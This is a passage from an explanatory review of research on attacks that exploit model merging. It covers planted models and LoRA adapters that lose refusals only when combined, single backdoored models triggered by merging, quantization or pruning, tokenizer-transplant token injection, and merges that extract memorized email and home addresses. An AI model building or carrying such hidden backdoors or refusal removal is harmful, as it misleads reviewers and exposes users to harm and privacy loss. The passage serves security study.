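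The merge settings strongly affect how harmful the merged model is. Li and colleagues multiplied the combined task vector by a scaling factor λ, where 0 gives the base model and 1.0 gives a full-strength merge. At 0.4 or below, the attack had little effect, and the Llama 3 merge had an ASR of 20.0%. Harm rose sharply at about 0.6 and was greatest at 1.0, which is equivalent to plain averaging. The usual Task Arithmetic coefficient of 0.3 for each of two models corresponds to a λ of 0.6, so a user who kept that default might get a much less harmful model than the headline results suggest.

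The attack also weakened when one model dominated the merge. When one Mistral constituent supplied 60% of the merge, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 84.8%. At 90%, the ASR fell to 46.9%, well below the peak but about 20 points above that of the more harmful constituent alone. An attacker would therefore prefer users who mix models in roughly equal shares, as plain averaging does.

Deleting part of the task vectors had mixed effects. The Llama 2 merge reached an ASR of 76.9% when DARE removed a fifth of the changes, but the Llama 3 merge fell to 14.2% when it removed four fifths. The ASR probably fell because DARE deletes entries at random from each model, so the hidden changes lose different parts and no longer fit together well. Mistral's ASR stayed above 63% at every deletion rate, and it is unclear why.

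The attack was more resistant to the trimming in TIES. The Llama 3 merge had an ASR of 56.0% when TIES kept only the largest 10% of weight changes and 88.1% when it kept half. The Mistral merge's ASR stayed between 76% and 84%. Much of the attack therefore depends on large weight changes, which survive trimming but might also be easier to detect by inspecting the weights.

### Useful adapters that remove refusals together

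The attack in *Colluding LoRA* damages the separate parts less. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a small set of numbers from which software can compute a change to those weights. A file called an adapter holds these numbers, and in this work it is less than 0.5% of the model's size. Multiplying out an adapter's numbers gives a task vector, and users combine several adapters by adding their task vectors to the same base model.

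The main experiment used two useful adapters, one that makes a model write in the style of Shakespeare and one that improves its mathematics. The training objective has the same structure as MergeBackdoor's, with refusals in place of labels. With only one adapter loaded, the model learns that adapter's skill and learns to refuse harmful requests. With both loaded, it learns to answer harmful requests while still responding normally to ordinary ones.

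The experiments used versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On AdvBench, models with a single adapter had attack success rates close to those of the originals, often 0.0%. With both adapters, Llama 3 reached 98.2%, and Qwen2.5 reached 100.0% or 91.1%, depending on which of two automatic judges scored the answers. The models with both adapters rarely refused harmless requests, and their MMLU scores stayed near those of the base models.

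*Colluding LoRA* trained its adapters on one part of AdvBench and tested them on another, so the AdvBench results partly reflect the similarity between test and training requests. The ASR was lower on HarmBench, a harder collection not used in training, but single adapters and pairs still differed in the same way.

A control experiment shows that the harm requires both planted adapters, not just merging. When researchers merged either one with an ordinary coding adapter, the model still refused at close to the normal rate.

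On their own, these adapters are much closer to being harmless and useful than TrojanMerge's constituents are. On Llama 3, the Shakespeare adapter cut perplexity on text in that style from 15.91 to 5.64, and the mathematics adapter cut perplexity on school mathematics problems from 3.49 to 2.03. The pair kept most of these gains, but not in every answer. In one example, the model with only the Shakespeare adapter explains how to make a sandwich in mock-Elizabethan English, while the model with both adapters gives a plain list of five steps. A user who wanted both skills might be disappointed by that answer but probably wouldn't become suspicious.

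Adding adapters at full strength also makes the attacker's task easier than averaging would. Both merging coefficients are 1, so they sum to 2 and the convexity guarantee doesn't apply. Two small amounts of harm could add up to a large one without any interaction between the adapters.

The measurements suggest that some of the harm does build up this way. *Colluding LoRA* tracks how the likelihoods of a harmful answer and of a refusal change as the adapters' strength increases from zero. Each adapter alone made harmful answers more likely, but not likely enough to appear. Refusals, however, stayed about as likely as in the base model with either adapter alone and became unlikely only with both. This drop in refusals looks like a true interaction, of the kind in the two-weight network.

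The harmful region around the pair is wide enough that small changes to the coefficients probably wouldn't restore the refusals. Plain averaging is a larger change because it halves both adapters, and the experiments don't show whether the attack would still work. MergeBackdoor and TrojanMerge both work under plain averaging or its equivalent.

The two attacks on refusals also change different parts of the network. TrojanMerge changes only the feed-forward layers, and the adapters change only the attention layers, which relate words to one another. A defender who watched only one kind of layer would miss one of the attacks.

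### How likely is anyone to merge the whole set?

All these results come from merges that contained every planted model. In real use, that is the hardest condition to meet because the attacker doesn't choose which models users merge. By contrast, the attack in *RogueMerge* needs only one malicious task vector.

It is much harder to get two planted models into the same merge than to get one in. If a user picks two models at random from 100 suitable candidates, the chance that the merge includes one particular planted model is 2%. The chance that it consists of one particular planted pair is 1 in 4,950, or about 0.02%. If the user picks four models, the chance of including the single model rises to 4%, and the chance of including the pair rises to about 0.12%.

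People don't pick models to merge at random, and an attacker can exploit that. *Colluding LoRA* suggests that the attacker could present the adapters as a matching set of tools, or recommend using them together in the documentation. Two models from the same publisher, with the same base and complementary skills, are a natural combination. The attacker also needs only one person to make and share the merge. Merged models are often more popular than their constituents, so many people could use a harmful merge without choosing the planted models themselves.

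However, recommending a merge can backfire on the attacker, because a careful reviewer then knows which merge to test. Testing would quickly expose TrojanMerge and the colluding adapters, since their merged models answer plainly worded harmful requests. A MergeBackdoor pair would probably pass, because the reviewer doesn't know the trigger. The backdoor is the more practical attack in this respect, though its demonstrated harm is milder.

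Splitting an attack across more adapters makes each one safer on its own, but it also makes users less likely to merge the full set. *Colluding LoRA* compares attacks with one to four adapters on Llama 3. A single adapter that removed refusals was clearly harmful on its own. Splitting the change between two adapters lowered their average individual attack success rate to the base model's level, and adding a third lowered it slightly further. A fourth added almost no benefit, and users would have had to combine all four. An attacker would therefore want about two or three adapters at most.

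Adding other models to the merge is a further obstacle to the attack. Li and colleagues merged only two models at a time, because they considered this the most common practice, so both models had to be planted. If a user averaged the planted pair with one clean model, the merge would contain two thirds of ΔW, and with two clean models it would contain half. Their scaling tests suggest that the attack starts to work near two thirds and that half is too little. The comparison is rough because the clean models' own refusal behavior would also affect the merge. MergeBackdoor still worked when clean models were added, but only in tests on image and text classifiers.

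An attacker loses little when a colluding adapter is combined with the wrong partner. The adapter still does its advertised job and refuses harmful requests, so users have no reason to complain, and it can stay online until someone happens to combine it with its counterpart. This is less true of TrojanMerge's constituent models, several of which would disappoint users on both safety and knowledge.

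Zhan and colleagues remove the need for a matching set by planting only one model.

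## Can one planted model turn harmful when merged with an innocent one?

Yes, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the innocent model will be. Zhan and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained 12 language models to behave well as released and badly after merging. When they merged each one with an ordinary public model by Task Arithmetic, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 90% every time. The 12 models also misbehaved after many kinds of quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, and pruning, which deletes weights or whole layers.

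In both the ETH attack and Merge Hijacking, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, the attacker uploads one model and controls neither the merge nor which models it is merged with. The model uploaded in Merge Hijacking already has a working backdoor, whereas the ETH models rarely misbehave before merging, even on the attacker's own inputs.

Zhan and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had demonstrated a similar attack on merged language models. MergeBackdoor and TrojanMerge had already done so with sets of planted models, so what Zhan and colleagues add is that one planted model is enough. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, from the same month, investigates the same possibility for backdoors that remove refusals. According to that paper, earlier merging backdoors mostly caused wrong labels or fixed outputs.

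### Treating a merge as a disturbance

From the attacker's side, merging is a change that a stranger will make to the planted model's weights. Let τ₁ be the planted task vector, τ₂ the partner's and α the planted model's share of the merge. The released model is base + τ₁, and the merged model is base + ατ₁ + (1 − α)τ₂. Subtracting one from the other gives the disturbance:

merged − released = −(1 − α)τ₁ + (1 − α)τ₂

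The attacker knows τ₁ but not α or τ₂, so Zhan and colleagues train with random noise in place of τ₂ and draw a new random α at each step. Over many steps, this makes a whole region of weights around the shrunken task vector harmful, so a real merged model is harmful if its weights fall anywhere in that region.

The two-weight network shows why the partner's identity matters so little. With the base at (0, 2) and the planted model at (2, 0), adding half of the planted task vector to the base is enough to reach the harmful point (1, 1). An equal merge also adds half of the partner's task vector, and the threshold for harm is still 0.5.

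| Partner's task vector | Partner's score alone | Merged weights | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.40 | (1.1, 1) | 1.10 |
| (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.44 | (0.9, 1.1) | 0.99 |
| (0, −0.4) | 0 | (1, 0.8) | 0.80 |
| (−1.6, 0) | −3.20 | (0.2, 1) | 0.20 |

All five partners are harmless alone, but four produce a harmful merge. The fifth does not, because it undoes most of the planted change to the first weight. Such a partner is unlikely in a model with billions of weights, because training for unrelated purposes does little to make two task vectors oppose each other so closely.

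Attacks with matching parts need a specific partner. TrojanMerge gives each model a disguise that only its counterpart cancels, so merging with an unrelated model leaves the disguise in place. The single planted model instead uses the public base model as its counterpart. Merging it with any other fine-tune of that base pulls its weights back toward the base, so almost any such fine-tune can trigger the harmful behavior.

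Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, use a similar idea to protect models from unauthorized merging. Without simulating a partner model, they train a set of weight changes to work at full strength and fail when scaled up or down. On eight image-classification tasks, the protected adapters for one CLIP image model averaged 88.1% accuracy on their own, the same as ordinary adapters. When they merged a protected traffic-sign adapter with an ordinary one for recognizing cars, accuracy fell on both tasks. So rescaling alone can make a merged model behave very differently from the released one, although making a merge fail is easier than making it produce a specific behavior.

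### Results for 13 transformations

Zhan and colleagues attacked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini. They planted three behaviors, each in its own copy of every model:

- **Jailbreak:** the model answers harmful requests that it refused before the transformation.
- **Content injection:** the model works the word "McDonald" into its answers to ordinary questions.
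- **Backdoor:** the model answers in Chinese when an English prompt contains a trigger phrase. Before the transformation, it answers in English even with the trigger.

That makes 12 planted models. Testing each with 13 transformations (five kinds of quantization, five of pruning and three of merging) gives 156 results. The ASR was at least 20% in 137 of them. The table shows each method's average and range across the 12 models.

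| Method | What it does to the weights | Average ASR (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | Rounds to 4 bits, using levels suited to a bell curve | 87 | 71–98 |
| FP4 | Rounds to 4-bit floating-point numbers | 95 | 89–98 |
| GPTQ | Rounds to 4 bits and adjusts other weights to compensate | 77 | 17–98 |
| AWQ | Rounds to 4 bits and protects the most important weights | 56 | 28–96 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | Rounds to 4 bits in blocks, each with its own scale | 51 | 10–95 |
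| Magnitude pruning | Deletes the smallest 20% | 95 | 90–99 |
| Wanda | Deletes 20%, judged by weight size and input size | 53 | 9–94 |
| SparseGPT | Deletes 20% and adjusts the rest | 43 | 15–83 |
| ShortGPT | Drops the three least influential layers | 47 | 4–95 |
| LaCo | Combines neighboring layers to remove three | 36 | 0–81 |
| Task Arithmetic | Adds scaled task vectors | 96 | 90–100 |
| TIES | Keeps large changes that agree in sign | 80 | 1–98 |
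| DARE | Deletes random changes and enlarges the rest | 65 | 11–99 |

The simplest methods trigger the planted behavior most reliably. GPTQ, AWQ, Wanda and SparseGPT use sample text to preserve the model's outputs or its most important weights, which probably preserves some of its good behavior too. The attack success rate also depends on the sample text. For the Llama content-injection model under 4-bit GPTQ, it was 16% with the researchers' default text and 82–95% with three others.

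A disturbance can also be too small to trigger the attack. On the same Llama model, 8-bit GPTQ gave an ASR of 3%. Wanda gave an ASR of 2% when it deleted a tenth of the weights and 98% when it deleted three tenths. Zhan and colleagues made the attack more effective under 8-bit quantization by starting from a model prepared with their earlier quantization attack, but the ASR under Task Arithmetic then fell from 100% to 43%.

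A planted model can be trained to misbehave in response to merging in particular, rather than to any change in its weights. When the researchers trained a version with only the merging disturbance, its ASR was 100% under Task Arithmetic and zero under NF4, Wanda and ShortGPT. Training for all the transformations together produced a broader sensitivity. The full Llama content-injection model had an ASR of 96–99% under five compression methods that the researchers hadn't trained for, and 15% under a sixth. But training for everything weakened the attack under ShortGPT, where the full attack reached 5%, compared with 74% for a model trained only for dropped layers.

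### Merging methods, shares and partners

In the main tests, Zhan and colleagues gave the planted model and its partner equal weight. Each cell below shows the ASR before merging, then after merging by Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE, in that order. The prompts for the backdoor contain the trigger.

| Model | Jailbreak (%) | Content injection (%) | Backdoor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 → 98 / 97 / 93 | 1 → 100 / 46 / 99 | 0 → 94 / 97 / 96 |
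| Qwen3 4B | 5 → 95 / 49 / 83 | 5 → 99 / 1 / 84 | 3 → 93 / 95 / 73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 → 94 / 96 / 34 | 7 → 98 / 98 / 24 | 8 → 96 / 96 / 18 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5 → 94 / 93 / 11 | 0 → 95 / 95 / 91 | 1 → 90 / 92 / 78 |

The Llama jailbreak result is the clearest case of merge-activated behavior from one planted model. The planted model complied with 6% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the original Llama model's 7%. The model it was merged with, Tulu 3, complied with at most 3%, but the merged model complied with 98%. Someone who tested the two models separately on these requests would have found nothing unusual.

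TIES and DARE are less predictable than Task Arithmetic. DARE gave weak results for all three behaviors in Qwen2.5, and TIES almost eliminated content injection in Qwen3. TIES may fail to trigger the behavior because it doesn't shrink every planted change. When TIES drops the partner's change to a weight because it is small or has the losing sign, the planted change can stay at full size, which keeps the merged model closer to the harmless released model.

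The backdoor also sometimes activates without its trigger. In most merges, the models answered no more than 3% of prompts in Chinese when the trigger was absent. But when merged using DARE, Qwen3 did so for 28%, which a user would quickly notice.

Whereas an inherited backdoor fades as its share of the merge shrinks, this attack gets stronger. With the Llama content-injection model and Task Arithmetic, the results were:

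| Planted model's share of the merge | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 77 |
| 0.8 | 61 |

The planted model is harmless at full strength, so giving it a larger share brings the merge closer to good behavior. A cautious user who gave an unfamiliar model only a fifth of the merge would get the strongest harmful effect. An equal average of five models would also give the planted one a fifth, but all the tests were merges of two models.

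Changing the partner made little difference. Four other community fine-tunes of Llama 3.1, including one for using software tools and one for grading answers, gave ASRs of 90%, 90%, 99% and 99%. This is good evidence for replacing the partner with noise. However, the researchers varied the partner and the share only for content injection in one Llama model, and an ordinary partner has no training that would oppose saying "McDonald". The jailbreak results with Tulu 3 are better evidence that the attack can work despite a partner's opposing training, since Tulu 3's own refusals didn't prevent the harm.

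### What the 20% threshold hides

Ordinary models almost never mention McDonald's or switch to Chinese without a reason, so even an ASR of 20% is strong evidence that the planted change caused those behaviors. The same rate is weaker evidence for harmful requests, because the original Qwen2.5 model already complied with 11% of them. Zhan and colleagues also don't report how often the original models complied after the same 13 transformations. Pruning, for example, might weaken refusals in a clean model too.

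The researchers also count a jailbreak as successful when another language model judges that the answer isn't a refusal. This standard is looser than requiring that the answer would help someone do harm.

With a threshold of 50%, the number of successes falls from 137 to 107 of 156. Merging loses the fewest.

| Transformation | Results | ASR above 20% | ASR of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 60 | 57 | 46 |
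| Pruning | 60 | 47 | 32 |
| Merging | 36 | 33 | 29 |

The main finding about merging therefore holds under a much stricter standard, but the claim to cover every kind of transformation looks weaker, especially for pruning. The 156 results also aren't independent, because they come from only 12 trained models.

Two other claims by Zhan and colleagues need correcting. They put the ASR before transformation at no more than 6%, which is true of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 but not of Qwen2.5. They also report that the ASR rose in every configuration except the Phi-4-mini backdoor under LaCo, but their results show that the ASR for content injection in Qwen3 fell from 5% to 1% after a TIES merge.

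### The cost in skills

On average, the planted Llama and Qwen3 models kept 91% to 101% of the original models' scores on five benchmarks. Zhan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores wouldn't easily reveal the attack. This conclusion is fair for the content-injection models but less so for the other Llama models. On HumanEval, a coding test, the original Llama model scored 63.4%, the jailbreak model 51.8% and the backdoor model 47.6%. These two planted models also lost 8 to 9 points on school mathematics problems.

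A user choosing a model for coding would notice a loss of 12 to 16 points. But models fine-tuned for one specialty often get worse at other tasks, so the user might have no reason to suspect an attack.

The researchers also checked whether the transformed models remained useful. After two kinds of quantization and one of pruning, the Llama content-injection model was 98–99% as capable as a clean model treated the same way. They don't give such figures for merges, so it is unclear whether merged models would be good enough for people to keep and share.

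### Ordinary fine-tuning can set it off too

A user who fine-tunes a planted model also changes its weights. Zhan and colleagues hadn't designed the attack to respond to fine-tuning, but they continued training two of the Llama models on harmless data and found that the outcome depended on the dataset.

| Fine-tuning steps | Content injection, CodeAlpaca (%) | Content injection, WikiText (%) | Backdoor, CodeAlpaca (%) | Backdoor, WikiText (%) |
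|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 71 | 5 | 93 |
| 200 | 0 | 73 | 14 | 94 |
| 400 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 95 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 88 |

WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, activated both behaviors within 100 steps, and they persisted. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions with answers, activated the backdoor only weakly and briefly, and it didn't activate content injection in any of these measurements. The researchers leave the reason open, but it may be that CodeAlpaca resembles the instructions and answers that taught the model to behave well, whereas WikiText has no questions or instructions. Two datasets and two planted models are too few to predict which fine-tuning would be risky, but they do show that harmless training data doesn't guarantee a harmless result.

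### One added token that becomes active in another model

All these merges combined fine-tunes of the same base. Merging models from different families poses an additional problem because they divide text differently. A tokenizer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model stores a row of numbers for each token, called an embedding. The same row can represent unrelated words in two families, so a developer has to give the models a shared vocabulary before merging their weights.

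A tokenizer transplant gives one model, the recipient, the tokens of another, the donor. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this step by adding a single token to the donor. The token has almost no effect in the donor, but after the transplant it can appear in nearly every answer the recipient gives.

The recipient has no embedding for a token that exists only in the donor, so the transplant tool has to construct one. It first expresses the donor's embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of tokens that both models have. It then applies the same weights to the recipient's embeddings of those tokens:

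donor's row ≈ β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

recipient's new row = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + …

This works well if the shared tokens have roughly the same relationships to one another in both models. Otherwise, contributions that cancel in the donor may not cancel in the recipient. Suppose two shared tokens have nearly identical embeddings in the donor, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), but the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the recipient. With weights of 3 and −3, the donor's row is (0, −0.3) and the recipient's is (3, −3), about 14 times as long. The real attack controls the row's direction as well as its length. It makes the token a poor match for the donor's internal activity and a good match for the recipient's typical activity, so the recipient is likely to produce the token whatever the prompt.

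Liu and colleagues measured the share of answers that contained the token, using general instructions, reading questions and mathematics problems. They first tested all 20 donor-recipient pairings of five small models. In 10 pairings, the token appeared in at least half of the recipient's answers to one or more kinds of prompt, but in no more than 5% of the donor's answers to any kind. In several others, it hardly ever appeared. In two comparison pairings, tokens with random embeddings never appeared in the recipient's answers, so adding any token isn't enough.

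The full set of 65 pairings included models of up to 14 billion parameters. When large donors supplied tokens to small recipients, the median rate was 93%. The attack was less reliable when small donors supplied tokens to large recipients. The rate averaged 65%, and the supposedly inactive token appeared in an average of 8% of the donors' answers. The attack also worked with three other transplant methods, but the results varied widely between pairings.

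Unlike the ETH attack, this one requires the attacker to choose a recipient in advance, read its public weights and know how the transplant tool works. Liu and colleagues designed tokens for 13 recipients from five families, all with the same Gemma 2 donor. On eight recipients, the average rate was above 99%. An attacker can partly get around the need to choose one recipient by adding several tokens to the donor. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues put five tokens for five recipients into one donor, and each recipient produced at least one of them in every answer to at least one kind of prompt. A token designed for one recipient sometimes worked on another.

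The attack also depends on the transplant being good enough to use, and many weren't, even without an attack. Giving Qwen3 0.6B the vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 26 to 596, and a developer would probably discard the result. Liu and colleagues list six pairings in which a clean transplant did little damage and the planted token still appeared in over 90% of answers on at least one kind of prompt. Five of these combine models from the same family (Gemma, Llama or Qwen), and the sixth combines Mistral with Ministral. The strongest evidence that a victim would keep the model therefore comes from closely related models, although unrelated models most need a transplant.

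The harm is also narrower than a model losing its refusals. The attacker chooses the text that the token displays, which could be an insult in the middle of a worked answer or a hidden tag for tracking the model. In some pairings, the recipient repeats the token endlessly and becomes useless. Anyone who ran the recipient would notice this immediately, but an occasional or invisible string could go unnoticed for longer.

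The transplant constructs a new row in the recipient, so it doesn't dilute the attacker's contribution as weight averaging does. The convexity argument doesn't apply because the donor and recipient don't share a weight space. Later merging doesn't dilute the row either. Liu and colleagues merged two attacked recipients with clean relatives by linear averaging, SLERP and TIES, and the token still appeared in at least 99.6% of answers. The clean models had no row for the token, so the merge copied the attacker's row unchanged.

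Fine-tuning removed the token only from some kinds of answers. After training on general instructions, one recipient produced it in 3% of answers to similar instructions but in 99% of continuations of Wikipedia text. A developer who tested only the kind of prompt used in training would wrongly conclude that the token was gone.

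## How can merging draw private data out of an aligned model?

A merged model can leak private data when one of the original models has memorized the data and another complies with requests for it. Suppose a company's model has memorized people's email addresses but refuses to reveal them, while an attacker's model answers any request for an address with a made-up one. Merging the two may produce a model that reveals the real addresses.

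The chance of a leak is the product of two probabilities:

P(leak) = P(the model starts to answer) × P(the details are right, given that it has started)

The start matters because an answer that begins cooperatively usually continues that way. To use invented figures, suppose the company's model starts to answer only 1% of the time but gets the address right in 90% of those cases, so it leaks the address 0.9% of the time. The attacker's model always starts to answer but is never right, so it leaks nothing. If their merge starts to answer 90% of the time and is right in 80% of those cases, it leaks the address 72% of the time. As in the two-weight network, the harm is a product with one factor from each model.

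### Stealing addresses from a shared merge

Lu, Zuo and colleagues tested this division of roles in *Merger-as-a-Stealer*. In their scenario, several parties each give a model to a trusted third party, which merges them and lets every contributor query the result online. No contributor sees another's weights or data. One contributor is the attacker, which knows the shared architecture, the public base model and the names of the people whose details it wants. After the merge, the attacker can only query the merged model and read its answers.

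The researchers trained the attacker's model to begin answering questions about personal details. The training answers stopped before giving any details, so the model learned to comply without learning anyone's data. The attacker didn't need to know the targets' names. When the researchers trained the model on questions about 200 other people and merged it with Llama 2, the merged model still revealed 70.5% of the targets' home addresses, compared with 73.5% when the attacker knew the names in advance.

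The researchers prepared five victim models by fine-tuning each on the details of 200 people, so that it memorized them, and then training it to refuse requests for them. For the refusal training, they tried both direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer in a pair over the other, and KTO, which uses single answers marked good or bad. Both methods treated refusing as the good answer and giving the address as the bad one.

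Some of the details were real names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of a collapsed energy company's emails that researchers often use as test data. Others came from LeakPII, the researchers' own set of 1,000 invented people. The score is the fraction of the 200 email addresses that a model reproduces exactly. The attacker's model had a weight of 0.2 in these SLERP merges.

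| Victim model | Highest score before merging (%) | Enron, DPO (%) | Enron, KTO (%) | LeakPII, DPO (%) | LeakPII, KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 17.5 | 27.0 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0 | 76.0 | 65.0 | 35.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0 | 76.0 | 41.5 | 59.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.0 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 12.5 | 32.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 68.0 |

Five models all score exactly 76% on Enron after DPO (152 of 200 addresses), which is odd because their scores differ widely in the other columns. If each model had an independent 76% chance of recovering each address, all five totals would match about once in 100,000 tries. With Task Arithmetic, three of the models again recovered 152 addresses and the other two recovered 151, and no merge recovered more than 152.

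That pattern looks like an upper limit on the score. Perhaps 48 of the addresses could never count as correct, for example because two people shared a name or the scoring program misread some formats. If so, the attack recovered nearly everything it could, and 76% understates its success. Lu and colleagues don't comment on the coincidence, so an error in the scoring is also possible. The figure is better read as a sign that most of the addresses leaked than as a measurement of any one model.

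LeakPII gives better evidence that the addresses came from the victim's memory. A model can sometimes guess a real email address from a person's name and employer, but each LeakPII address contains a random number of several digits, so a model is very unlikely to produce one exactly unless it has memorized it. Scores on LeakPII vary widely, but even the lowest, 12.5%, is far above what guessing could achieve.

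The researchers never merged the victim models with a harmless model, which would have been an important comparison. Zhe and colleagues found that ordinary merges kept their refusals, but every model in those merges got its refusals from the same base model. In these experiments, only the victim model had learned to withhold these addresses. Any partner without that training might weaken the refusals, so some of the leak could have happened without an attacker.

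The victim models had also memorized the data unusually well. The researchers trained them on it using ten different wordings for requests and answers about an email address. They cite earlier work in which most extraction methods recovered fewer than 10% of email addresses with a single question. A model whose training data contained an address only once, in a long document, would probably leak much less.

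A direct privacy test would expose the attacker's model, but Lu and colleagues argue that the third party would miss the attack because it checks only whether a model has its advertised skills. To test this, they built attack models from three specialists and gave each a share of 0.4 in its merge. The merge with the coding specialist leaked 24–27% of the addresses, and its HumanEval score fell only from 23.8% to 20.1%. The merge with the instruction-following specialist leaked 63–65%, but its HumanEval score fell from 36.6% to less than 7%. The merge with the mathematics specialist leaked 46.0–47.5%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 64% to 45%. A skills test would therefore raise doubts about the last two merges.

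### Too little or too much of the attacker's model

The attack works only when the attacker's merging coefficient is within a certain range, which Lu and colleagues put at about 0.05 to 0.4. Below that range, the merged model still refuses. Above it, the victim's share shrinks, and the merged model answers readily but makes up the details.

Their results for Qwen show both effects. In two of the five merges, they added an unmodified base model as a third model, which lets the attacker's and the victim's shares vary separately. The last two columns give the proportion of exact matches.

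| Attacker's share | Victim's share | Base model's share | Home addresses (%) | Bitcoin addresses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 35.5 | 25.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 49.5 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 47.5 | 33.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 65.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 55.0 | 2.0 |

The Bitcoin results closely follow the victim's share. The exact-match rate was at least 25% when that share was 0.80, 16.5% when it was 0.75, and at most 2% when it was 0.70. The limiting factor seems to be how well the merged model retains the data. For home addresses, the attacker's share matters more, and the score mostly rises with it up to 0.25. The merged model seems to retain the addresses well enough, and the remaining obstacle is its refusals.

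A Bitcoin address (a public account identifier that can't be used to spend the money) is a string of about 34 random letters and digits, and one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each character right 97% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.97³⁴) of getting all 34 right. At 89% accuracy per character, the chance is about 2%. A LeakPII home address has a house number, a common street name and a large city, so it contains perhaps seven uncertain pieces. The same drop in accuracy would lower the chance of a perfect answer only from 81% to 44%.

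Length can't be the whole explanation, though. When Llama 2 was the victim model, the merged model reproduced 74% of the Bitcoin addresses but only 17% of the much shorter email addresses. Lu and colleagues don't explain this reversal.

Other research on averaging supports the idea that merging weakens memorization. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on overlapping sets of news articles. They measured memorization with a ratio that is 1 for the original GPT-2 and falls as a model memorizes a text. Each fine-tuned copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The averaged model scored about 0.66 on articles that only one copy had seen, and 0.24 on articles that all three had seen. So it kept most of what all three copies had memorized and lost much of the rest.

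Zaman and colleagues therefore proposed merging as a way to protect privacy. Their finding is compatible with the attack because their averages gave each model only a third of the weight. The attack requires the victim's model to have most of the weight, and in the Qwen tests it never had less than 0.70. An equal average of two models would give the attacker 0.5, which is outside the window. An equal average of five would give the attacker a suitable 0.2, but the victim would also have only 0.2. This condition limits the attack considerably, since the third party sets the coefficients. The attack would suit a merge that adds a small amount of an outside model to a trusted one.

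### A model trained to fill in the blanks

*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar theft through public repositories, using an attack called PhiMM. A user has a model fine-tuned on private documents, downloads a mathematics, medical or coding model, merges the two and puts the result online as a chatbot. The downloaded model has the advertised skill, but the attacker has also trained it to restore details blanked out of a document when it receives a special instruction. The attacker then sends the chatbot that instruction and a document with details missing.

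The attacker in PhiMM needs to know much more than the one in *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, because PhiMM requires the text around the missing detail. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), which studies data theft when several parties train one model without pooling their data, distinguishes between attackers who hold part of a training text and those who know only something about a person, such as a name. PhiMM's attacker could be someone with a redacted court judgment, but not a stranger who has only a name.

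The victim models in PhiMM had no special training to refuse requests for private data, so the attacker's model adds skill at retrieving the data rather than compliance with the requests. Guo and colleagues compared PhiMM's instruction with two older methods. One gives the model the text before the missing detail and lets it continue, and the other asks it in ordinary language to fill in the blank. The table shows the share of details each method recovered from Llama 3.2 3B after fine-tuning on Enron emails.

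| Method | Before merging (%) | After merging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 17.4 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary request | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Special instruction | 3.3 | 27.4 |

Merging raises the best recovery rate an attacker can get from 17.4% to 27.4%. The best method on the unmerged model is to have it continue the text, while the best on the merged model is the special instruction. Guo and colleagues report an increase of 730% because they compare the special instruction on both models, and it recovers only 3.3% before the merge. The ten-point gain is a fairer measure of what the merge adds, since an attacker would have no reason to use that instruction on the unmerged model.

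The unmerged model scores low partly because it doesn't follow the required format. The scoring program looks for the details after a certain label, and the attacker trains the model to restore the full text first, between markers. The unmerged Llama model produced the opening marker in 128 of its Enron answers, compared with 14,186 for the merged model.

The same gap between the two comparisons appears across the experiment, which covered four small models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen) and three sets of documents. Across the 12 combinations of model and document set, the rate for the special instruction rose by an average of 12.7 percentage points, while the rate for the best available method rose by 4.9. Most of the gain was on Enron. On court judgments, the rate for the best method rose by 2 to 4 points, and on the third set, AI4Privacy, it rose by no more than 2.

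Continuing the text worked less well after merging in all 12 combinations, which is further evidence that merging damages the victim's memory. The attack still succeeds because the new retrieval skill more than makes up for the loss.

Unlike Lu and colleagues, Guo and colleagues included merges with harmless specialists. Averaged over the three sets of documents, the special instruction recovered 2.8% of details from the victim Llama model alone, 2.7% after a merge with a harmless specialist and 15.4% after a merge with a disguised attack model. So merging doesn't produce this retrieval skill without the attacker's training. The attack models were also well disguised, since merges with them scored 48.3% on medical questions and 44.8% on mathematics, compared with 49.0% and 50.3% for merges with harmless specialists.

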